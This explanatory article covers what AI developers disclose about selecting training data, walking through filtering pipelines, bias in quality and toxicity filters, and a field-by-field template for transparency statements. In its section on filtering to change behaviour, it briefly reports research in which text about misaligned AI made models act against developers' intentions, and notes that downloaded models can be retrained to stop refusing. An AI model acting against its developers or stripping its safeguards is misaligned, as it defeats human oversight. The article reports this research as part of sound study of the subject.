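# Transparency statements on how AI training data is selected: what they should say and whether outsiders can judge the values behind them

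## How training data is selected and what a transparency statement is

A transparency statement is a developer's published account of what data an AI model learned from and how the developer chose and processed that data. Statements range from one sentence in a product announcement to a long technical report released with the data itself. The European Union and California now require many developers to publish one in some form.

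A transparency statement of this kind covers curation, which includes all the choosing, filtering, weighting and rewriting of data before and during training. A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next word across trillions of words, most of them from the public web. No developer can read that much text. According to GenLaw, a project on generative AI and the law, developers pick whole sources of text and then run automatic filters to remove individual documents. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from this large body of mostly collected text. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with smaller sets of examples and ratings.

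### One web page on its way into a model

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a page through the whole process. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step behind the institute's language model of the same name, and the institute has also released the data and code. The example used here is an imaginary page from a patients' forum, on which a woman describes her recovery from breast surgery.

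A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, first has to reach the page. The Olmo team took its web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, using 104 snapshots that run up to the end of 2024. For academic PDFs, the team ran its own crawler, which obeyed robots.txt (the file where a site owner lists what crawlers should not visit) and did not bypass paywalls.

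Text extraction then removes the menus and page code, leaving the woman's words. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training sets, found that models trained on text from either of two dedicated extraction tools scored at least 2.5 points higher on tests than models trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies.

Rule-based filters come next in Olmo 3. They drop pages whose address is on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. For example, a two-line forum post could be dropped just for being too short.

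A small language identification model estimates which language a page is in. The Olmo team keeps only English pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a widely used public collection of web text, gives the usual rule, which is to keep a page if its score for English is at least 0.65. That figure is a threshold, the score at which a filter switches from removing an item to keeping it. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of documents pass this threshold and describes a collection in other languages built from the remaining 60%.

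Developers remove duplicate text, keeping one copy, because a model that sees the same text again and again tends to memorise it. If other sites have copied the forum thread, the Olmo team's software deletes exact copies, then near-copies (it keeps the most recently crawled one), then long passages that recur across pages. Removing duplicates can also make the data worse. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all its crawls at once, only 10% of one older crawl remained, and it contained more adverts and keyword lists than the text the team had removed.

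A quality classifier is a model that scores documents for "quality" so that the developer can drop the low scorers. It learns what counts as good from examples. For Olmo 3, the good examples were collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations, and the bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. The woman's post will tend to score higher the more it reads like a helpful answer to a question. The team sorted all pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers of quality.

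Toxicity and safety filters aim to remove hateful, obscene or dangerous text, and sometimes personal data. GenLaw describes the common method as a small, fast classifier, and warns that toxicity scores can track other features of a text, such as sexual explicitness. A filter could therefore penalize the forum post for its frank words about the body. To filter personal data from its PDFs, the Olmo team instead asked whether each document was of a type meant for the public. Under this rule, a conference paper that lists its authors' employers is kept and a bank statement is removed. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs that had reached that stage.

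Mixing sets the proportion of the training data that comes from each source and topic. The Olmo team trained many very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of tests. It then gave science, mathematics and software far more weight than they have on the web. Within each topic, it repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times and left out the worst. Web pages make up 76% of the final mix, and the rest is mainly academic PDFs, code and mathematics.

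| Stage in Olmo 3 | Web documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 |
| After rule-based filters and language identification | 38.8 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 |

The selection process keeps about one document in eighty. Many of the discarded documents are duplicates or are not in English, so the share of distinct English text it keeps is considerably higher.

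After pretraining, the developer uses material made specifically for training. The data the Olmo team added in an intermediate stage included multiple-choice questions that an OpenAI model had written from Reddit discussions. The team's post-training data includes model-written answers with the reasoning spelled out, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. At other developers, people do some of the writing and rating. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites investigative reports that large AI companies gave annotators in Kenya traumatising work without job security.

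Other developers run the steps in a different order and lose documents at different points. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports removing around half of all documents for not being English, then 24% of the remainder for poor quality and 12% as duplicates. The steps have changed little since. The recent pipeline described in *CORTEX* (2026) still includes text extraction, language identification (now in several passes) and removal of exact duplicates.

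### Where judgement enters

Each step applies a curation criterion, which is the rule, score or instruction the developer uses to keep an item, remove it or give it more weight. Some criteria follow from technical facts. The *DataComp-LM* team found that its two extraction tools led to models of similar performance, so few people would object to its choice of the one that ran eight times faster.

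A value choice is a curation decision that technical facts alone cannot settle, because it depends on what people hold to be good, harmful or important. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, is an example. Its developers had a model made by Meta rate pages for educational quality, trained a classifier on the ratings and applied it to the whole collection. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, so a one-point change adds or removes about four trillion tokens. The threshold is recorded as a number in a configuration file, but it reflects a decision that a page is worth learning from if one company's model rates it as educational. Other criteria could favor different pages, such as the woman's account of her surgery, which may be very useful to the next patient even if it has little to offer a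 school pupil.

Developers can set the threshold by training a model on each version of the data and keeping the version that gives better test results, but they still have to judge which tests to use. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced their tests with sets that favoured question answering, mathematics or coding, the same procedure produced different data mixtures. Training a large model can also cost millions of dollars, so developers cannot train one for every possible definition of "toxic", and results from small models do not always carry over to large ones. GenLaw concludes that many curation decisions are made without much validation.

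### From research practice to legal duty

The idea that dataset makers should document their data is older than today's chatbots. Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups, most of them in the United States, proposed standard forms for documenting data and models. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) trace each form to a precedent outside computing. Dataset nutrition labels imitate the panel on packaged food, datasheets for datasets imitate the sheets that accompany electronic components, and data statements follow the way medical and social researchers describe the people they study.

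Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, begin their form with a "curation rationale", which states which texts the makers included and their goals in selecting them. To show why data statements are needed, they invent a case in which an American hospital builds a system that detects disease outbreaks from Twitter posts, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The system fails in Abuja because its language-identification component was trained on edited British and American English and discards most local posts as "not English". With a data statement for that component, the Abuja staff could have anticipated the problem.

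*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) covers more kinds of data with a longer list of questions, on motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. Dataset makers using it describe how they cleaned the data, including whether they removed any items, but don't have to justify what they did. Companies adapted the idea, and *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents a form from Google that covers the "processes and rationales" behind a dataset. The paper draws on more than 20 finished cards.

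Scale and secrecy then weakened the voluntary practice. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection from 2020, has an extensive datasheet, but according to GenLaw it covers only a tiny fraction of what one could ask about the contents. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 essay by Yacine Jernite, traces Google's disclosures from a fully reproducible dataset in 2019, through datasheets and summary descriptions in 2021 and 2022, to a single sentence about the data for its PaLM 2 model in 2023. By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all information about its pretraining data. Jernite names the likely motives: the data may be a competitive advantage, its use may be unlawful, and documentation takes work. A voluntary norm does little to make a company with such motives disclose its data, and Jernite called for a legal minimum.

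Legislators have since made some disclosure compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the template for the summary came out only nine days earlier, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). A Californian law, AB 2013, requires high-level summaries of the datasets used to train generative systems. Shen and colleagues credit these rules in part to the researchers who had argued for nutrition labels. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that disclosure is the most common instrument in the copyright policy proposals it examines.

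Bender and Friedman wrote mainly for engineers who must decide whether a dataset suits a task, and who usually have the dataset itself. A legally required summary must also serve authors, regulators and members of the public, who have only the summary and may have good reason to distrust it.

### Complete, true, defensible

Such a reader needs to find out whether a statement is complete, whether it is true, and whether its values are defensible. Each question requires different evidence.

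A reader judges whether a statement is complete by comparing it with a list of what it should contain. That list may come from a statute, an official template or the reader's own purpose, and lists from these sources can differ widely. For example, a person who wants to know whether a model learned from her own data needs a way to query the dataset, and Shen and colleagues point out that no current policy requires developers to offer one. A developer may therefore complete every field the law requires without answering her question.

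Checking whether a transparency statement is true requires evidence from outside it. Gebru and colleagues warn that they did not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. Much of this work is modelled on food labels, which can be inaccurate. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. Training data is harder to test than food. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so an outsider who fails to draw the text out has learned little. Even a reviewer with access to the disclosed data must still establish that the developer used it and that the developer used nothing else. The second is very difficult, because the reviewer does not know which missing texts to look for.

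A developer could disclose its toxicity classifier, the threshold and the share of medical pages that the filter removed, and an auditor with full access could confirm every figure. Somebody would still have to decide whether a model less prone to obscenity is worth the loss of patients' accounts of their own bodies, including the woman's forum post. That decision needs a standard. Public opinion, official norms and ethical theory could each supply one, but they may conflict. GenLaw attributes the disagreement about what belongs in a dataset partly to disagreement in society about what generative AI should be able to do.

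A reader cannot assess a filter that the developer has left out of the statement, and will misjudge a filter if the developer gives a false removal rate for it. Until someone checks the statement, a reader who judges the values in it is judging only the developer's description of itself. Approving of the data also doesn't mean approving of the model, because a developer can give minority views more or less weight during training. Shen and colleagues therefore hold that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

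## Finding the value choices in a data pipeline

A developer can disclose only the decisions it has noticed. Many value choices enter a pipeline as a default setting, a downloaded word list or a dataset that somebody else cleaned, and nobody on the team remembers making them. Writing a transparency statement therefore starts with listing these choices. Each entry should record what the developer decided, whom the decision affects and how to measure the effect.

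Researchers usually compare removal rates by running the filter on texts from known groups and calculating the share of each group's texts that it removes. Web pages seldom reveal who wrote them, so much of the difficulty is finding texts with a traceable author or subject.

### What counts as good text

An early and influential study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), examined the quality classifier used to select training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The classifier learned to tell ordinary crawled pages from a reference set (the examples that define good text) made up of Wikipedia, books and web pages that were popular on Reddit. The researchers rebuilt the classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They could use each school's address to link its newspaper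 to census figures for the area.

Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas received higher scores, but each effect was modest. Across the 968 schools with full data, the average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the school and area characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more for individual articles. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The imaginary patient's first-person forum post about her surgery would probably lose points in the same way.

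Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality to test whether it favours well-funded schools because they produce better writing. The scores did not differ significantly between articles from news outlets with good and poor records for accuracy. For essays from an English-language exam, the question answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. These results are strong evidence against better writing as the explanation, although fact-checkers, examiners and prize juries have preferences of their own, as the researchers acknowledge.

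*AboutMe* (2024), by Lucy and colleagues, examined authors more directly, using the pages where website owners describe themselves to document what filters for English pretraining data remove. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites it for the finding that quality filters often systematically exclude whole communities and topics.

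Developers have since tried many other definitions of quality. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on crawled texts in African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, and in the mainstream English associated with White Americans. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores, which makes removal more likely. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia text in their reference set. Nobody can therefore infer a filter's effect on a dialect from the name of its reference set, so the developer has to measure it.

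Deas and colleagues also searched 12 public training collections for African American Language. It made up 0.18% of documents in a collection with little filtering and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset chosen for educational value. These figures are probably too high, because native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts they checked that the detection software had picked out of C4, a widely used web collection. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Some texts with these features came from company social media accounts imitating the dialect. A count of documents can therefore overstate how well a collection represents a community.

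In smaller languages, the reference set can lead a filter to score local content lower. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a filter that scores pages by how many of their letter sequences also occur in a sample of Somali Wikipedia. Its developers say it ranks news lower when it contains many Somali proper nouns. A model for Somali speakers could therefore learn less about the people and places in their news.

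Researchers disagree about whether strict quality filtering is worth such losses. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models trained several times on a small, strictly filtered dataset consistently beat models trained once on a larger, less strictly filtered one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, while standard filters like RefinedWeb's keep only 13% of the data. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages at scale, and small "golden" sets lack the diversity that pretraining needs. Differences in language, model size and data supply may explain part of the disagreement. A developer that calls a strict threshold a technical necessity should point to experiments on its own data.

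Those experiments depend on the tests the developer picks. *FineVision* (2025), which describes an open collection of images and text, cites 2024 work by Pouget and colleagues on the effects of keeping only English captions. This filter weakened a model's cultural understanding but raised its scores on Western-centred tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have counted it as an improvement. FineVision's developers rated their data on four kinds of quality and got the best results when they ignored the ratings and trained on everything.

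### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

A word list is the simplest safety filter. C4's builders took a web crawl from April 2019 and dropped every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the collection with and without this step. The filter reduced it from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (about 21%). Long pages are more likely to be removed because a single listed word is enough.

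The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with 6.2% of those in English associated with White speakers. It also disproportionately removed text about LGBTQ+ identities. Because such a list matches words without regard to context, it can remove a sex education page along with pornography.

Some lists come from settings with very different needs. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a release of the multilingual OSCAR collection, based its adult-content filter on a blocklist of about 3.7 million entries that is usually used to control internet access in schools. The list also covers sites where users may post adult material, including several social networks. A rule that suits a classroom may remove a lot of text that adult users would want a model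 to be trained on, so the inventory should record where each list came from.

Classifiers use more context, but they differ in what they flag. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples from an August 2024 crawl and counted the mentions of named people that each filter removed. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. Readers therefore learn little from the word "toxicity" in a transparency statement unless the developer also names the tool.

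The filters also differed in whom they affected. A filter based on a list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality classifier that used popular web pages as its reference set removed more mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). It let through 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, so a developer cannot rely on a quality filter to remove harmful text. The study covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, so it cannot show how the filters affect text about private individuals.

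*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to gender identity and world region. Its percentages cover only sentences that at least one of four filters flagged, so they compare how often each filter flags each group and are not removal rates for the web as a whole. Among these sentences, the sexual word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier used for the Dolma collection flagged 8.1%. The developer's choice between these two tools therefore largely determines whether such sentences stay in the data.

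The same researchers asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students could also name the harm in keeping a sentence and the harm in removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. This figure can't be generalized to all filters, because there were only two judges and the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The method is still useful for an inventory because it records both harms. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence on how doctors examine warts, but a student wanted to keep it because removing it would deprive patients of health information. The students' reasons also conflicted. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sexual services because the wording treated women as goods, and to keep others because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

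### Language, place and time

Language identification also determines which English counts as English, as in Bender and Friedman's hypothetical case of the Abuja hospital. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns that a confidence threshold can remove non-standard and minority English from training data in the same way. The C4 team required a probability of 0.99 that a page was in English and the FineWeb team required 0.65, but they used different software, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Each developer would have to run its own tool on text in known dialects to see what each threshold removes.

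A single quality threshold may also be too strict for one language and too lenient for another. *propella-1* (2026) compares six European languages in FineWeb2, whose developers applied the same processing to each. The collections differed in quality, educational value and the amount of commercial text, probably because the web differs from one language to another. A developer could aim for equal standards or equal coverage across languages, and which is fairer is not a purely technical question.

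Developers also decide how much of a page to discard. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese, removes a whole document when any part of it exceeds a quality limit. Its developers acknowledge that this removes some documents that are mostly good, and that filtering by paragraph would save them but make the pipeline more complex. The loss mainly affects pages with mixed content, such as long forum threads in which one participant posts spam.

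Filters can also favour text that will remain accurate. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) treats timeliness and cultural scope as separate criteria and reports that filtering for text with lasting value had a substantial effect on model performance. Such filtering would tend to favour reference works over local news. Stating the criterion at least allows outsiders to object to it.

### Sources and their weights

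Much of the selection happens before any filter runs. OpenWebText, a public copy of the data behind an earlier OpenAI model, consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit's users in 2016 were 71% male. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents, with large British and American news outlets at the top. For C4, Dodge and colleagues estimated that servers in the United States host 51% of the pages. Servers in India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, host about 3% as many pages as those in the United States. Server location is a rough guide to where authors are, but hosting arrangements alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

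Source weights can also change the cultural content of the data from one training stage to the next. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million samples for cultural content, such as customs, festivals, food and social norms.

| Dataset | Use in training | Share of samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
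| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference ratings | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instructions, written by a multilingual community | 68% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline through the later stages, although their totals show more cultural content in the preference data than in the larger instruction set. Part of the drop comes from their method, because they tagged whole pretraining documents but only the user prompts in post-training data. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counts as culture. The broad contrast is too large for these problems alone to explain, and much of it comes from subject matter. Mathematics makes up about 42% of the tagged samples in Dolci and 89% of those in OpenThoughts. A developer that trains for mathematics may not think of this as a decision about culture, but it reduces the share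 of examples that mention any particular way of life. The Aya figure shows that a developer can get a different result by asking different people to write the data.

Political content raises the same problem of what to weight and against what standard. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify samples from six datasets. Most documents were neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's pretraining data, 2.6 to 1 in The Pile, and 6.3 to 1 in the instructions used for Olmo 3's post-training. In a test on news articles, the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger.

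The study also compared positions in the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88. Eight issues and three model families make a small sample, and a correlation does not prove that the data caused the models' positions. The study measured finished collections rather than the effect of any filter. Positions were very similar across different pretraining collections, which suggests that the English-language web influences the overall balance more than the details of curation do.

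A developer could keep the web's political balance, aim for equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, or try to match the opinions of an electorate. Each option depends on a view of fairness, and the last also requires choosing a country. Keeping the web's balance therefore belongs in the inventory of value choices, even though the developer has removed nothing.

### Filtering to change how a model behaves

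Some curation explicitly aims to limit what a model knows or change how it acts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that removing hazardous knowledge from pretraining data gives open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, safeguards that resist tampering. Someone who downloads a model may be able to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but restoring knowledge that the model never acquired should be harder.

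The developer must still decide which knowledge is dangerous and how much harmless science it is willing to lose along with it. That loss would mostly affect students, doctors and researchers working near the forbidden subject. The developer can estimate the loss by measuring what share of ordinary textbooks and papers in neighbouring fields is removed, and by testing the finished model on those fields.

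Toxicity filtering involves a similar trade-off. Stranisci and colleagues cite 2024 work by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text reduced unsafe output but also lowered scores on standard tests. Stranisci and Hardmeier, citing the same work, add that the filtered models were worse at recognising toxic text. A developer therefore has to weigh how likely a model is to produce abuse against how well it can help moderators find it.

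Text about AI can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

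This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled the data. But the models were small by current standards, and the size of the effect in a commercial model is uncertain. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment during pretraining as well as afterwards.

A developer that follows this advice has to decide how AI should appear in its training data. Adding favourable stories leaves existing criticism in place, but removing unfavourable text could also remove journalism about the AI industry, including the developer itself, and the model might then give poorer answers about the risks of AI. The developer has a conflict of interest here, which is a good reason to list this choice separately. It can count documents about AI by type and attitude before and after the intervention, and test what the model can still say about real failures.

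### Rewriting and the choice of raters

When a developer rewrites a document, the source remains in the data in a changed form. *Deep Ignorance* includes instructions for a model to turn a dense scientific document into a graduate lecture or a multiple-choice exam. The lecture version must keep all technical terms and numerical data and add rhetorical questions and real-world connections. These instructions reflect choices about which parts of a text matter and what tone suits them. A rewrite that keeps every number could still lose an author's doubts or the way a patient describes her pain. A removal rate doesn't measure such losses, so a reviewer has to compare samples of the originals with their rewritten versions.

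In post-training, people rate a model's answers, and their ratings often train a reward model, which scores new answers and so steers further training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and mainstream English. The models' accuracy in matching human preferences was on average 4% lower on the African American Language texts, and they frequently gave those texts lower scores. Mire and colleagues point to subjective judgements and unrepresentative sampling in the preference data as possible sources of such bias.

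Recruiting raters from the affected group helps, but they may still disagree. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language which texts a model could appropriately generate and which reinforced stereotypes. The three barely agreed on the first question and did not agree at all on the second. The paper also cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A developer may therefore need to include enough of a dialect in the data for a model to understand it, and to decide separately whether the model should write in it.

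### An inventory checklist

The table lists the choices to look for. A developer that did not take a step should say so in that row.

| Choice | Who may be affected | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and crawling | People whose sites the crawler misses | Count documents by website, country and date |
| Language identification | Speakers of dialects and people who mix languages | Run known dialect texts at several thresholds |
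| Reference set or quality instructions | People who write differently from the examples | Score texts from known groups and read the lowest scorers |
| Word lists, site blocklists and toxicity classifiers | Groups whose names or lives involve the flagged words | Compare removal rates, and have people judge the harm of keeping and of removing |
| Removal by page or by paragraph | Authors on pages with mixed content | Sample the removed pages and estimate how much good text they held |
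| Weights and repetition | Subjects, cultures and viewpoints that lose share | Compare their shares before and after weighting |
| Removal of hazardous knowledge | Students and professionals in neighbouring fields | Measure removal of harmless texts and test the finished model |
| Text about AI | Critics of AI and users who ask about its risks | Count such text by type and attitude before and after |
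| Synthetic rewriting | Authors whose claims or wording change | Compare originals with rewritten versions |
| Raters and reward models | Groups missing from the pool of raters | Report who rated, and compare scores on matched texts |
| Tests used to pick the final data | Groups that no test covers | List the tests and add some for the missing groups |
| Inherited datasets | Everyone affected by earlier filters | Trace each dataset back to its unfiltered source |

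The last row is the easiest to miss. Deas and colleagues identify training collections that include C4 and then filter it further. Such a collection inherits the C4 word list's effects on dialects unless its builder has restored what the list removed, even if the builder never used a word list. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3, another openly documented model, so a single early decision can affect several developers. A developer who describes only its own filters in a transparency statement could call the processing light when most of the removal happened upstream. Where the unfiltered source no longer exists, the developer should at least name the dataset, its version and the filters that its makers reported.

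An inventory can also understate how much text is removed if the developer measures each filter alone. Three filters that each remove 10% of a group's texts will together remove 27% if they act independently, and less if they overlap because they react to the same words. The developer therefore needs the removal rate for each step and for the whole pipeline, calculated from the same starting texts.

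The available labels limit what a developer can measure. Researchers can trace a school newspaper to a district or a famous name to a database, but neither method would identify a patient posting on a forum. A developer should keep the groups it cannot measure on the list and mark them as unmeasured. If it leaves them out, the inventory will mainly cover the people who are easiest to identify.

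## Writing the statement, field by field

Once a developer has an inventory of its value choices, it can write an entry for each one, but no authority has settled what an entry should contain. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training DataBrief* finds no accepted standard for training data transparency, although scholars have made several similar proposals. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask what AI companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions the information might inform. The same questions apply to a single filter. A company choosing a dataset needs to know how often the filter makes mistakes, while a patients' group may care more about how much writing on illness the filter removed.

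### Ten fields for every filter

The costs in the table are rough estimates for a team that still has its files and experiment results.

| Field | What to write | Who needs it most | Cost to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The problem the filter should solve, and for which users of the model | Members of the public | Minutes |
| Criterion | The full rule, word list or prompt, and the name and version of any model that applies it | Researchers who want to rerun the filter | Almost nothing, because the developer already has the file |
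| Reference set | Its sources, size and date, and who chose it | People who write differently from the examples | Low |
| Threshold | The number, the scale, and sample pages from just above and just below it | Auditors and researchers | Under an hour |
| Removal rates | The share removed overall and by language, dialect, topic and source | Affected groups and regulators | Days or weeks, mostly spent finding labelled texts |
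| Known errors | How often the filter wrongly keeps and wrongly removes a page, and who judged that | Companies that build on the data | Low if a test exists, otherwise days of labelling |
| Alternatives tried | Other criteria and thresholds, with their results | Critics who would have chosen differently | Low for past experiments, high for new ones |
| Reason for the choice | Which test results or values decided the matter | Anyone who wants to contest it | An hour or two |
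| Who decided and who objected | Roles, and the substance of each objection | Regulators and auditors | Little time, but some risk to staff |
| Date and later changes | When the filter ran, and what changed in each version | Users of older versions | Low |

Measuring removal rates takes little computing. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that scoring 15 trillion tokens for educational value took 6,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. At the same speed, scoring a sample of 15 billion tokens would take about six hours. A random sample of 1,000 texts from a group is enough to estimate a removal rate near 90% to within about two percentage points.

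For a strict filter, the developer should also give the share of texts kept. If a filter removes 90% of one group's texts and 95% of another's, the removal rates look similar, but the filter keeps twice as large a share of the first group's texts.

Experiments require the most compute of any item. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 models to test its design choices, which took an estimated 80,000 H100 hours. A developer that has already run such tests only has to publish the results. One that copied someone else's filter can write that it tried no alternatives, which is also useful to know.

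Wherever possible, software should copy the statement's numbers from the configuration file. The FineWeb paper gives the threshold for a filter on repeated lines as 0.1 in its main text and 0.01 in an appendix table, and reports the same share of tokens removed in both places. Anyone rebuilding the filter would have to guess which threshold is right.

The field on objections rarely needs names. A role such as "outside adviser on health" lets an auditor see whether anyone with relevant knowledge took part, and omitting names gives junior staff some protection.

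### A worked example: FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb-Edu is a good example because Hugging Face, the company that developed it, published the prompt, the ratings and the classifier. Meta's model Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages drawn at random from a single 2024 crawl, and Hugging Face then trained the classifier to predict those ratings.

The prompt asks whether a page could be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". Llama 3 builds up a score from 0 to 5 by adding a point for each condition the page meets:

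1. It has some basic information on educational topics, even if adverts surround it.
2. It covers matters relevant to education but doesn't align closely with educational standards, and may be superficial or disorganised.
3. It is suitable for educational use, coherent, and introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula.
4. It is highly relevant and clearly written, like a textbook chapter, and not too advanced for grade school students.
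5. It is outstanding, with detailed reasoning and no complex or non-educational content.

The Llama 3 statement must also justify the total in up to 100 words. The developers kept pages with a classifier score of at least 3, which left just under 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

The third condition determines what a score of 3 means. The imaginary patient's account of her breast surgery might earn the first point for basic health information, and perhaps the second. But it doesn't introduce concepts from a school curriculum, so it would probably fall below the threshold, however accurate or useful it is. A reader who knows the threshold but not the prompt could not work this out.

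The paper's datasheet covers this filter in one sentence. The table shows that sentence beside an entry assembled from the paper's main text, its appendices and the classifier's documentation (Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*).

| Field | Vague entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not stated | To select pages useful for teaching schoolchildren, and so raise models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning |
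| Criterion | "a filtering step based on our educational content classifier" | Llama-3-70B-Instruct rates pages with the prompt printed in full, and a classifier trained on its ratings scores every page |
| Reference set | Not stated | 460,000 random pages from one 2024 crawl, all rated by the model |
| Threshold | Not stated | 3 out of 5 after rounding, so any score above 2.5 passes |
| Removal rates | Not stated | 91% of tokens. Business, entertainment and travel lose share, while education and history gain. Rates by dialect: not measured |
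| Known errors | Not stated | In a test on 46,867 pages, the classifier missed 38% of those that Llama 3 had rated 3 or higher, and 24% of the pages it kept had a lower rating |
| Alternatives tried | Not stated | Other thresholds and several prompt formats, including a single overall rating |
| Reason for the choice | Not stated | A threshold of 3 gave the best average score on a named set of tests |
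| Who decided and who objected | Not stated | Only the developers can supply this |
| Date and later changes | Not stated | First released in 2024, with a list of what changed in each update |

The paper as a whole is unusually open, and its datasheet is only a summary. But someone who reads just the datasheet, as a busy regulator might, would learn almost nothing about a step that removes nine-tenths of the data.

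The entry on errors also shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. Hugging Face reports an F1 score of 82% for the classifier at this threshold. F1 combines how many of the kept pages belong in the dataset with how many of the pages that belong there were kept. The company's published table of correct and incorrect predictions gives an F1 of only about 68% for the educational pages. Averaging that with the much higher score for the other pages gives just under 83%, so the reported figure is probably an average of the two. The 82% and 68% figures both measure agreement with Llama 3's ratings, which the developers treated as correct, so they do not show whether a teacher would agree with the classifier.

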